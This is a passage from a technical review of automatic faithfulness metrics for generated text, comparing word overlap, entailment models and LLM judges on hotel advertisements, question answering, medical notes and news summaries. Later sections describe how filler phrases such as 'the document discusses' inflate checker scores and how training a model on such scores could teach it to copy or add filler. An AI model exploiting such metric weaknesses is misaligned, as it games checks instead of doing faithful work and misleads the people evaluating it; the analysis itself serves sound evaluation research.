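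Only ModernBERT did better than coverage. The gap was 0.04, which with 120 texts could easily be chance unless the two scores nearly always agree. The gap between coverage and AlignScore was similarly small. But coverage clearly did far better than the older NLI models and the whole-text similarity scores.

The full results cover 39 scores, including several versions of most methods. With so many scores and a small dataset, the best result is probably partly due to luck. Luck probably helped ModernBERT more than coverage, because the researchers tried ModernBERT after two older NLI models had failed, while coverage is the most obvious overlap score to try.

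Correlations also varied widely between versions of the same metric. BERTScore reached 0.57 only in its precision version, while the more usual F1 version reached 0.39. AlignScore can give either a yes/no probability or the three NLI probabilities. Its smaller model had a correlation of 0.28 using the yes/no probability and 0.58 using the NLI probabilities, and its larger model reached at most 0.48. Someone choosing a version without human labels could easily have picked one that did much worse than coverage.

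Similarity scores for whole texts failed because a highlight and its description are always about the same hotel, so the similarity stays high even when the highlight contains a small invented detail. The older NLI models' results are harder to explain. Their largest correlation, 0.18, was in the wrong direction, since highlights with a higher probability of contradiction had slightly fewer reported errors.

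### The same scores on new advertisements

Schmidtová and colleagues also tested the scores on 496 new highlights by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a newer Google model. Two crowd workers per highlight marked the words they considered wrong and chose one of three error types: "non-checkable" (absent from the description), "misleading" (taken out of context) or "incorrect" (in conflict with the description). For each type, a highlight's human score was the number of workers who marked an error of that type (0, 1 or 2).

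The correlations, which appear in the paper's appendix, fell sharply. The signs are again reversed.

| Score | First set | New set, any error | Non-checkable | Misleading | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT entailment | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Coverage, word forms | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore, best version on the first set | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
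| BERTScore precision | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| BLEU without penalty | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The paper attributes the fall to the coarser labels, which allow only three values instead of a percentage. The ceiling formula for graded labels can be used to check this. Each group of workers marked an error in about 42% of the highlights. These totals don't show how often the two workers marked the same highlight, but the highest possible correlation is about 0.92 if they marked errors independently and about 0.86 if they agreed as often as possible. Coarse labels alone should therefore have reduced coverage's correlation from 0.63 to between 0.54 and 0.58, but it fell to 0.17.

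The highest possible correlation is lower for incorrect facts, between 0.47 and 0.59, because workers marked them in only 6% to 8% of highlights. That limit would reduce a correlation of 0.63 to between 0.30 and 0.37, but the actual correlation was 0.05.

Unreliable workers explain much more of the fall. Only 33% of workers passed both attention checks (Schmidtová and colleagues gave this figure as 24% in their preprint). While 76% marked something in the highlight with an obvious error, 49% also did so in the highlight without errors. The researchers seem to have kept everyone's work, because 124 workers with eight regular texts each account for all 992 annotations.

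The two checks let us estimate the effect of this noise. If half of the highlights are unfaithful and workers mark errors at the same rates as in the checks, one worker's verdicts would correlate at 0.28 with the truth, and the total from two workers at 0.38. A score that would correlate at 0.63 with perfect labels would correlate at only about 0.24 with the two-worker totals, which is close to the observed 0.17.

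This estimate may be too pessimistic, because workers marked errors in only 42% of highlights, a smaller share than in the error-free check. The estimate can instead use the review by the company's specialists, who confirmed an error in 28 of 60 marked spans. If the same share of marked highlights contained real errors, and workers caught 76% of the unfaithful ones, the total from two workers would correlate at 0.53 with the truth. Coverage would then fall to about 0.34, so noise would explain a little over half of the drop.

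The change of generator could explain the rest. Gemini may have rephrased the descriptions more freely than PaLM 2 did, or made fewer blatant errors, which would have left less variation for a score to detect. The cause affected word overlap as much as the trained metrics, so it cannot be something that applies only to trained metrics, such as unfamiliar errors from a newer model.

Recalculating the first set's correlations with two randomly chosen annotators per highlight would help separate these causes. If the correlation for coverage stayed well above 0.17, the remaining difference would have to come from the new texts or the less careful workers.

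The low correlations for incorrect facts are particularly hard to interpret because the labels for error types are even less reliable than the labels for whether there is an error. Only about half of the workers who noticed the obvious error in the attention check called it "incorrect". But incorrect facts also matter most to the company. Its specialists judged that 13 of the 60 marked spans would have a low business impact, 13 a medium one and two a high one, and incorrect information was the most frequent cause of a higher impact. The study therefore provides no evidence that either score detects the most harmful errors.

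### Language models as annotators

Schmidtová and colleagues also asked three language models to mark and explain the errors in the 496 highlights. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, and Gemma 3, a Google model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. The table shows how many highlights each annotator marked with each error type. One highlight can contain several types.

| Annotator | No error | Non-checkable | Misleading | Incorrect |
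|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, group A | 288 | 87 | 98 | 39 |
| Workers, group B | 287 | 118 | 85 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 | 347 | 11 | 96 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 172 | 121 | 199 |
| o3-mini | 492 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

GPT-4o marked errors in 96% of the highlights and often gave nonsensical reasons. The researchers then told the models to accept rounded numbers and enthusiastic adjectives, and added an example without errors, but this made the models mark more errors. The few errors that o3-mini marked were real, but it missed nearly all the others. Gemma 3 came closest to the workers' totals, although it rarely marked a detail as absent from the description.

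Annotators can reach similar totals while marking different words. The researchers measured agreement with F1, counting any overlapping spans as a match. For the longer descriptions, F1 was 0.34 between the two groups of workers, 0.19 to 0.26 between GPT-4o and the workers, and 0.16 between Gemma 3 and the workers.

The paper concludes that no model agreed with the workers as well as they agreed with each other, but this is true only for the longer descriptions. On the shorter ones, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.289 with group B, slightly higher than group A's 0.284. When the error type also had to match, GPT-4o's F1 with group A was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between the two groups of workers. With human agreement this low, the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o or the workers were better at finding errors.

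The comparison on the attention checks is also unfair. The paper contrasts Gemma 3 and o3-mini, which both found the obvious error, with the 33% of workers who passed, but that percentage covers both checks together. On the obvious error alone, 76% of workers marked something and 39% also chose the right type.

Other research is more favorable to language models. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared them with skilled human annotators on three tasks, including finding errors in text generated from data. The models agreed only moderately with the humans but made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers, at a fraction of the cost. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared annotations of translation errors and found an F1 of 0.51 between human annotators and 0.39 to 0.44 between four language models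 and the humans. One of the four, Qwen3.5-397B, was better than a second human at predicting which segments a human would consider free of errors. The extreme results for GPT-4o and o3-mini are therefore not typical of language models.

### Answers to questions about a passage

In question answering, coverage came close to GPT-4. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* took 50 questions from each of three datasets and had four language models answer them from a relevant Wikipedia passage. Annotators rejected passages that did not fit the question, which left 544 of the 600 answers. Two graduate students judged whether the passage supported each answer fully, partially or not at all, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 86% of the answers and scored 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement.

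About 85% of the answers were fully supported, 9% partially and 6% not at all. The study counted only full support as faithful.

| Metric | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Coverage (K-Precision) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Q² (question answering, with an NLI model) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| FaithCritic (trained on dialogue) | 0.11 | 0.09 |

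Coverage may have done even better than this table suggests. Because 85% of the answers were faithful, a score without ties could reach a correlation of at most 0.61 with the yes/no labels, while GPT-4's yes/no verdicts could reach 1. Coverage's 0.50 is about four fifths of its maximum and corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.9. A yes/no judge with GPT-4's correlation could have an AUC of at most 0.87 on these answers, and would have 0.77 if it judged as many answers faithful as the annotators did. Part of this difference comes from the format, since a yes/no judge cannot rank answers that receive the same verdict.

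The annotators' examples suggest why coverage worked. Answers with no support usually contained a short fabrication. Asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils, Flan-T5 answered "1835", although the passage explains that pencils never contained lead. If the passage doesn't mention that year, the answer's coverage is 0. Partially supported answers are harder to detect because they tend to keep the passage's wording and change a detail. One passage gives a dragonfly's maximum speed as 22 to 34 mph and its average cruising speed as 9.9 mph. GPT-3.5 changed these to "around 30" and "about 10-15", which barely affects the overlap.

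The result is less certain because only about 80 of the answers were unfaithful, so a few unusual ones could have changed the correlation noticeably. The study also pooled answers from four models, one of which, Flan-T5, had much higher coverage than the others in a larger run on questions from Google searches. Its answers averaged 94%, compared with 65% to 69% for the other three models. If Flan-T5 was also more faithful, pooling raised the correlation.

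A later test avoided this problem by comparing two answers to the same question. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) used 50 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered once with a Wikipedia passage and once without it. In 96% of cases, coverage gave the higher score to the answer that people considered more faithful. A method that uses GPT-3.5 to check each statement did so in 95%.

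This was an easy test, because a model that hasn't seen the passage is unlikely to use the same words, and because the test required only a choice between two answers. Ispas and colleagues found that the unfaithful answers often had middling coverage scores that overlapped with those of the faithful ones, so coverage was much less useful for judging a single answer. Two of the language models they tested, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 70B, separated the two groups more clearly.

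### Medical notes

Schmidtová and colleagues also cite research on medical notes in support of simple metrics. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues asked five doctors to evaluate notes on 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, the doctors listened to the recording, took their own notes and then corrected five other notes, four by language models and one by the doctor who had held the consultation. They also listed every incorrect statement and omission. The work took each doctor about 30 hours.

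The generated notes contained an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. The human notes also contained errors, with an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. In one human note, the consulting doctor described vomit as "bilious", which the patient never said.

The researchers tested 18 metrics, including ROUGE, BERTScore and Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. The metrics compared each generated note with the consulting doctor's note, the evaluator's own notes and the corrected version of the generated note. None of the metrics used the transcript. The table shows Spearman correlations, with signs set so that higher is better. The last column uses the best match among the three references.

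| Metric | Correction time, consulting doctor's note | Correction time, corrected note | Incorrect statements, best of three references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The correlation of 0.78 is high but nearly circular, because the distance between a note and its corrected version counts the doctor's changes, and more changes take longer to make. ROUGE-L precision has a similar advantage in detecting incorrect statements. When a doctor deletes a false sentence, the original note's precision falls because it is measured against a corrected note that no longer contains those words. Both advantages depend on having the corrected note, which a developer who uses a metric instead of asking doctors won't have.

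Note length is also a simpler explanation for the correlation between Levenshtein distance and incorrect statements. Longer notes have more room for errors, and the number of sentences alone had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of incorrect statements, only slightly below the 0.56 for Levenshtein distance.

Levenshtein distance lost its advantage when some of the same researchers evaluated notes on 20 real consultations. Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, had a doctor write a checklist of all the facts discussed in each consultation. Three other doctors used these checklists to judge how accurate and complete the generated notes were. With the original doctor's note as the reference, Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.003 with their judgments. With the checklist as the reference, the correlation was 0.28, which was still not statistically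 significant.

ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.43 with the doctor's note to 0.64 with the checklist, while BERTScore's rose from 0.38 to 0.58. A checklist includes even irrelevant facts, so it is closer to the source than an ordinary reference. These results give some support to measuring word overlap against a complete account of the consultation. But the human judgments combined accuracy with completeness, so the correlations don't show how well ROUGE-L detects unfaithful statements.

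### What do the three settings have in common?

In the first two settings, the output is short and usually repeats words from its source. An answer has to name something in the passage, and a highlight something the hotel offers. Most faithful outputs therefore overlap a fair amount with the source, and an invented detail stands out.

Medical notes do not fit this description well. The generated notes averaged 21.5 sentences, and doctors write in a shorthand that patients don't use. In one mock consultation, the patient mentions diarrhea for the last three days, and the doctor writes "3/7 hx of diarrhea" in the note. Only "of" and "diarrhea" could match the transcript. Coverage against the transcript would probably penalize good notes for standard abbreviations, although Moramarco and colleagues did not test this.

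Word overlap detects errors more easily when they add new material, but such errors weren't clearly the majority in any of the three settings. Among the new hotel highlights, workers marked misleading details almost as often as unsupported ones. In question answering, partially supported answers, which tend to change details of the passage, outnumbered completely unsupported ones. From the doctors' comments on the medical notes, the researchers counted 17 hallucinations and 34 incorrect statements, such as one saying that the brother had diabetes when it was the mother.

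The BBC summaries also show that word overlap can do poorly even when outputs are short and the errors are added material. It hardly tracked the summaries' faithfulness, probably because even the faithful ones contain many words that the article lacks. How well word overlap works therefore seems to depend more on how closely faithful outputs follow the source's wording than on the type of error.

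### Do trained metrics transfer poorly to new kinds of text?

The texts in all three settings differ from those most trained metrics were trained on. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that simple scores compared so well because trained metrics lose accuracy on unfamiliar texts, while word overlap requires no training. The question-answering study draws a similar conclusion from the low correlation of FaithCritic, which was trained to detect hallucinations in dialogue.

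Other evidence supports this hypothesis. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026), a study of health summaries, cites earlier research showing that NLI models perform worse when the type of text changes. In *TRUE*, simple word overlap had a higher AUC than both entailment methods, but on only one of the three dialogue datasets. *KoBLEX* (2025) tested metrics on legal questions that require several steps of reasoning. An existing faithfulness score had a Pearson correlation of 0.07 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for word F1.

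But the legal result may have another explanation. An LLM judge with detailed instructions for this task reached 0.85, and *KoBLEX* attributes the difference to the instructions. Word F1 may also have had information that the faithfulness score lacked, because in question answering it usually compares an answer with a reference.

The strongest evidence against a general problem with trained metrics comes from the hotel study itself, where the best score came from ModernBERT, an NLI model with no special training on hotel advertisements. The older DeBERTa models also lacked such training but failed completely, so unfamiliarity with the texts cannot explain the difference. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that ModernBERT is newer and learned from more data, which could have made it better at handling new kinds of text.

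*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes the same progression in research on news summaries. Early NLI models did poorly, but SummaC later outperformed word overlap, although its NLI models hadn't been trained on news summaries either. Broad training doesn't guarantee success, though. AlignScore was trained on NLI, question answering and search tasks, but even its best version had a slightly lower correlation than coverage on the first set of highlights.

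Another possibility is that word overlap did unusually well in these settings, rather than trained metrics doing unusually badly. Q² allows a rough comparison because both *TRUE* and the question-answering study tested it. Its correlation of 0.29 in question answering corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73, which is below its average of 0.81 in *TRUE* but above its results on both sets of BBC summaries there. Coverage, at roughly 0.9, was far above the averages of 0.64 to 0.69 for the overlap scores in *TRUE*, although part of that gap comes from using precision instead of F1. In question answering, then, the high score for overlap accounts for more of the difference than any loss of accuracy in Q².

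A direct test of the hypothesis would run the same metrics on familiar and unfamiliar texts, with the same annotation procedure, similar shares of faithful outputs and similar amounts of copying. If the amount of copying differed, the gap between trained metrics and word overlap could change because either one did better or worse. None of these three studies ran such a test. Their results are good evidence that a trained metric can do worse than counting words on a new task, but only weak evidence that the unfamiliar type of text is the reason.

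## Do these scores detect faithfulness or copying?

Text copied from its source is usually faithful, so a score that measured only copying could still agree with human judgments on many datasets. This probably explains much of the success of some older trained metrics. Newer entailment models detect errors that a measure of copying would miss, but adding copied sentences, or even meaningless filler, still raises the scores of many trained metrics.

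### The spurious-correlation argument

Durmus and colleagues first point out that a metric's correlation with human judgment depends on the test data. They imagine a test of metrics for chatbot replies in which every reply is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do extremely well on this test, although good grammar alone doesn't make a good reply.

They call such an attribute a spurious correlate, meaning that it correlates with human scores on the evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. A metric is spuriously correlated with the attribute if it meets two conditions:

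1. The metric correlates highly with human scores on the evaluation data but not on the test set.
2. The metric still correlates with the attribute on the test set.

They argue that word overlap is a spurious measure of faithfulness because a faithful summary and an unfaithful one can have the same overlap. They compared density, which rises with the length of word sequences copied from the article, with two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE. The comparison used SummEval's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which 16 systems generated. FactCC is a BERT model trained on artificially altered article sentences. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary.

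Density agreed with the human scores about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. Both trained metrics also correlated more strongly with density than with the human scores:

| Metric | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The pattern was similar for chatbot replies that had to agree with a Wikipedia passage. Coverage and density both did significantly better than two trained metrics. The trained metrics correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with human judgment (0.30 and 0.37).

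Comparing the two columns exaggerates the problem, because ties in the human scores limit the correlations in the first column but not the second. If the human scores came from SummEval's experts, who gave most summaries the top rating, no metric without ties could have exceeded a correlation of about 0.68 with them. DAE reached 56% of that maximum, which is still below its 0.76 correlation with density, but accounting for noise in the human ratings would narrow the gap further.

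DAE also seems to measure more than density. If density had a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores, a score made of density plus unrelated noise would have had a correlation of only 0.76 × 0.38 = 0.29 with them.

### What happens when systems copy less?

After studying single summaries, Durmus and colleagues compared whole systems to find data on which overlap is no longer informative. They measured how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as the human ratings did, then repeated this for "abstractive faithful" systems, those with a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30.

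They also built a new metric designed to depend less on copying. It uses Electra, a language model similar to BERT, and the same artificial training data as FactCC. During training, a second component learns to predict the summary's density from the model's internal representation, while the model adjusts that representation to make the prediction harder but keep it useful for judging faithfulness. The table gives the share of system pairs ranked in the right order.

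| Metric | All pairs | Abstractive faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC data with Electra | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained against density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Coverage did poorly even across all pairs, probably because nearly every word of a typical CNN or Daily Mail summary appears in the article. Density did as well as DAE in both columns.

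The fall in the second column is weaker evidence than it looks. All the systems in this group have human ratings between 4.5 and 5, and any imperfect metric does worse when systems are so close in quality. There are also few pairs to rank, since eight systems, for example, would give only 28. The small number of pairs may be why most of the figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation of 0.76 between DAE and density comes from all 16 systems, so it doesn't show whether DAE still tracked density within this group, as the second condition requires.

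The last two rows are more convincing because they compare the same model with and without training to stop it relying on density. This training reduced the metric's correlation with density to 0.28, compared with 0.59 for FactCC, and improved its rankings in both columns. The improvement suggests that relying on density had made the model worse at judging faithfulness. But 59.2% is not far above guessing, so the new metric was still a poor way to choose between good systems that rephrase.

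### Why entailment models can learn to measure overlap

An NLI model can learn to rely on word overlap because overlap often gives the right answer in its training data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined MultiNLI, the collection that Maynez and colleagues used for their entailment score. Among the examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, they found 2,158 where the premise entails the hypothesis and 261 where it does not. A model that always answered "entailment" for these examples would be right 89% of the time.

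The exceptions do little to stop a model from learning this shortcut. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to treat missing negations as a special case and keep using the shortcut everywhere else.

To test for this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs. They tested four models that had been trained on MultiNLI and had scored well on its test set. The models were nearly always right on the pairs where the shortcut works, but on the rest, most accuracies were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%.

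BERT did best on pairs with rearranged words, but it got every pair of the simplest kind wrong, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

Falke and colleagues ranked summaries using models of the same types as three of these four (decomposable attention, ESIM and BERT). The shortcut would explain why all their models accepted the false claim that a house "was built for inspection".

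The training data seem to cause these mistakes more than the models do. Other research had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so it had the information it needed. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the models made fewer of these mistakes. HANS therefore shows that an entailment score can amount to an overlap score, but the extent depends on the model and its training.

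### Can surface features replace a trained metric?

A later study asked how much of the metrics' performance simple features could reproduce. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small neural network to predict human labels from six features:

- ROUGE-2 against the source
- the share of the summary's named entities that occur in the source
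- the similarity between summary sentences and source sentences, according to BERT
- the share of new words
- the share of new sentences
- the ratio of the source's length to the summary's

The network was trained and tested on different datasets. The comparison included a GPT-based judge and two trained checkers, UniEval and MiniCheck. UniEval answers yes/no questions about a summary, and MiniCheck was trained on artificial examples to check claims. Figures are AUC multiplied by 100.

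| Method | Documents | Summaries that answer a query | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features only | 76.4 | 84.1 | 64.0 |
| QuestEval | 81.6 | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| SummaC, trained version | 81.3 | 84.0 | 53.1 |
| UniEval | 79.3 | 86.0 | 64.1 |
| MiniCheck | 86.4 | 90.0 | 74.2 |
| AlignScore | 86.9 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-based judge | 85.5 | 90.5 | 69.5 |

The surface features came close to QuestEval, SummaC and UniEval. They beat the first two on dialogue but scored lowest of all on documents. They trailed AlignScore, MiniCheck and the GPT-based judge everywhere, by 5.5 to 10.5 points. The network also had the advantage of training on human labels, and BERT similarity is not a simple feature.

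Ramprasad and Wallace also trained networks to predict each metric's scores instead of the human labels. The predictions had Spearman correlations of 0.66 with SummaC, 0.56 with MiniCheck, 0.55 with AlignScore, 0.52 with QuestEval, 0.46 with the GPT-based judge and 0.41 with UniEval. They point out that the metrics might rely on the features given to the networks, but that these correlations don't prove it.

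The caution is justified because, on two kinds of summary, even a metric that reproduced the human labels perfectly would have seemed to depend on surface features. If half of the summaries are faithful, the network's AUCs of 76.4 and 84.1 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.46 and 0.59 with the human labels, so the features predicted human judgment about as well as they predicted the metrics. This argument is weaker for dialogue, where the correlation with the human labels would be only about 0.24.

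The later version of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (NeurIPS 2025) replaces the AUC comparison with a test on easy and hard examples. Summaries that the network classified with high confidence are easy if the classification was correct and hard if it was wrong. Every metric did worse on the hard summaries. The performance of QuestEval and SummaC fell sharply, while that of UniEval, MiniCheck and the GPT-based judge fell less.

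Part of this fall could come from labelling mistakes, because a correct, confident prediction will seem wrong when the human label is wrong. Suppose that a tenth of the labels are wrong at random and that the network classifies 80% of the summaries correctly. About 31% of the summaries where the network and the label disagree would then have a wrong label, compared with 3% of the rest. Even a perfect metric would look much worse on the hard summaries. But this problem affects all metrics, so it doesn't explain why some fell much more than others.

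### Corrections, harmless edits and filler

Editing a summary gives more direct evidence, because researchers can change its faithfulness and its wording separately. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had labelled unfaithful, along with versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT model rewrite the unfaithful summaries without changing what they claimed, for instance by paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering them. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the original, and the rewritten versions about the same as the original.

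The GPT-based judge came closest to changing its scores only when errors were corrected. AlignScore and MiniCheck also gave corrected summaries clearly higher scores, but their scores changed after several kinds of harmless edit too. SummaC and UniEval scores changed more after harmless edits than after corrections, and QuestEval's average score didn't change after corrections. Some of the changes after harmless edits may have been justified, since the GPT model could have introduced new errors while making the edits, although Ramprasad and Wallace believe this was rare.

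Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source often raised a score as much as correcting the error did. This is partly due to averaging. If a summary's only sentence has an entailment score of 0.04, adding a copied sentence with a score of 1 raises the average to 0.52, although the error is still there. Coverage has the same weakness, because the copied words reduce the proportion of invented ones.

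Text with no information could also raise scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in each metric's top-rated summaries, and chose the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence saying that the summary is consistent with the document. On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its errors.

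In a smaller comparison of 115 summaries, such phrases raised scores three to eight times as much as switching from small language models to larger ones such as GPT-4. The table shows four examples the researchers picked by hand, with the average of the two separate scores added for comparison.

| Metric | Summary alone | Filler alone | Both together | Average of the separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
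| SummaC, trained version | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is exactly what averaging would give. SummaC and AlignScore rose by more than averaging would explain. A high score for the filler alone may be reasonable, since the filler makes no claim about the article's subject and some definitions of faithfulness ignore such remarks, but letting that score offset an unsupported claim is a mistake.

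Some filler did not raise scores, and a general remark about complex topics lowered them on every metric. The phrases that inflated other metrics' scores hardly changed QuestEval's. The GPT-based judge gave lower scores when these phrases were added, and its explanations sometimes described the added phrase as misleading. But the judge's scores rose when a disclaimer about possible errors replaced the whole summary.

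A different weakness of the GPT-based judge was that its own knowledge affected its verdicts. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles, some of them altered to support a false claim. It scored an unsupported claim above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles. This rose to 3.1% with the altered articles, where the supported claim was false and the unsupported one true. When it scored the true but unsupported claim higher, it was probably judging factuality instead of faithfulness.

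### Which errors does each score catch?

Coverage and entailment should react differently to different changes. The table shows what happens in principle when someone alters a faithful text.

| Change | Effect on coverage | Label from a perfect NLI model |
|---|---|---|
| Two names trade roles | none | contradiction or neutral |
| A "not" disappears | none | contradiction |
| A "not" appears | small fall, or none if the source contains "not" | contradiction |
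| A number changes | small fall, or none if the new number is in the source | contradiction |
| New words express the same facts | large fall | entailment |
| An invented detail appears | fall, if its words are new | neutral |

Coverage can stay high when an output swaps two people's roles. In one example from *TRUE*, the source credits Tommy Lee as a producer and Michael Beinhorn as the drummer, but the output says, "The tracks were produced by Michael Beinhorn and have Tommy Lee on drums." Twelve of its 13 words occur in the source, so its coverage is 0.92, and the only missing word, "have", is harmless. Its density is only 2.9, compared with 13 for an exact copy, because the swap breaks up the copied runs.

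The example comes from PAWS, a dataset in which faithful and unfaithful sentences both share most of their words with the source. Word F1 did no better than guessing there, while ROUGE-L and T5-11B did well. Large NLI models can therefore learn to recognize the swaps that BERT missed in HANS. ROUGE-L probably did well because many of the faithful paraphrases kept the original word order, which freer paraphrases would change.

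Coverage is nearly useless for checking negation, since almost any long source contains "not" somewhere. NLI models get more exposure to negation because it is common among the contradictions in their training data, but they can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of contradiction. Ramprasad and Wallace give the example of an author who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day, which they reword to say that the author "did not realize" that it was not on that day. The meaning is the same, but rewordings like this lowered the scores of MiniCheck and UniEval in particular. A low score for a sentence with a negation may therefore be a false alarm.

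**Changed numbers and names.** In another example from *TRUE*, a source reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly died aged 92, and the summary gives her age as 87. Measured against the source sentence, the summary has a coverage of 0.67, which would rise to 0.75 with the correct age. The wrong age is one of four summary words that don't appear in the source sentence. The other three, "activist", "age" and "of", are harmless.

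*R2D2* (Nan, Flores and colleagues, 2022) tested wrong names and other details in sentences written from tables. A detail in each sentence was replaced with a similar one, usually from the same column of the table, such as one Assyrian king with another. An NLI model accepted 86% of the original sentences and 36% of the altered ones, though some of the altered sentences may still have been true. ROUGE-1 fell only from 100 to 90 and BERTScore from 100 to 98, but these scores compared the sentences with the originals rather than with the table. A 10-point fall is easy to see in this experiment, but ordinary rewording could easily cause a larger one.

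An entailment score should have its clearest advantage over word overlap on true paraphrases, since overlap penalizes every new word. The advantage is real but incomplete. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia tested five more recent metrics on 11 datasets and found that they were biased against outputs that are heavily paraphrased and outputs that use distant parts of the source.

Coverage detects added facts more easily than any other error, as long as they use words that aren't in the source. This may be why word F1 beat T5-11B on BEGIN, one of the dialogue datasets in *TRUE*, where overlap differed unusually widely between faithful and unfaithful replies. An NLI model may miss a small addition in a long, otherwise correct sentence.

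Errors that rearrange or alter the source's own content are harder for trained metrics to detect too. *BUMP* (2022) is a collection of summaries, each with a single error introduced by a person so that researchers could compare error types in isolation. Its experiments showed that existing metrics needed to become more sensitive to intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the source. *TRUE* also examined 180 examples that at least one of its three best metrics got wrong, and found that 21 contained errors too subtle for the metrics. In one, the source calls "philately" the English version of a French word, but the output calls it a French word.

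For hotel texts, neither type of score had more than a near-zero correlation with incorrect facts, though the human labels there were unreliable.

### Is a measure of copying still useful?

A score that depends on copying can still be informative. Whether density counts as spurious depends on the test set used for comparison, and a company may never have to score texts like the ones in that set. Overlap will separate the company's faithful outputs from its unfaithful ones as long as the faithful ones always reuse the source's words and the unfaithful ones don't. Coverage's good results in question answering are an example.

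The relationship between these scores and faithfulness can change from one model to the next, and the scores alone don't show it. A new model's scores would fall if it rephrased more, even if it made no more errors, and would rise if it copied whole sentences but combined them misleadingly. Human labels for the old model's outputs would not reveal either problem.

There is also good evidence that some entailment scores measure more than copying. In *TRUE*, T5-11B did well on the BBC summaries in QAGS, where overlap scores did no better than guessing, so it could hardly have been measuring overlap alone. The case against DAE and FactCC therefore does not necessarily apply to larger models with better training data, even if copying still influences their scores.

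### What happens when someone optimizes for the score?

A score that measures faithfulness well on ordinary outputs can stop doing so once developers use it to select outputs or train models. Copying from the source is the simplest way to raise coverage, density or an entailment score, but it doesn't guarantee a useful summary.

The correlations for DAE suggest how much selecting summaries by score could increase copying. If a developer generates ten summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. If the correlations in SummEval also apply to these ten summaries, density would rise by 1.5 × 0.76 = 1.1 standard deviations, while the human rating would rise by only 1.5 × 0.38 = 0.6. The chosen summaries would be more faithful on average, but the increase in copying would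 be about twice as large.

Training a model to maximize a score creates the same pressure over many more attempts. The model could also learn to add filler like "the document discusses", even if nobody intended this. Tracking coverage alongside an entailment score would help developers notice both problems, because coverage rises when a model copies more and usually falls when it adds filler that isn't in the source.

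## How do cheap scores compare with newer checkers on text from recent models?

Most of the human labels discussed so far are for summaries from systems built before 2021, or for answers and advertisements from language models of 2023 and 2024. A score that agreed with those labels may do worse on text from newer models. Newer models rephrase more, which lowers coverage. They also tend to make smaller mistakes, such as a wrong date in an otherwise accurate sentence, which are harder to detect with these scores.

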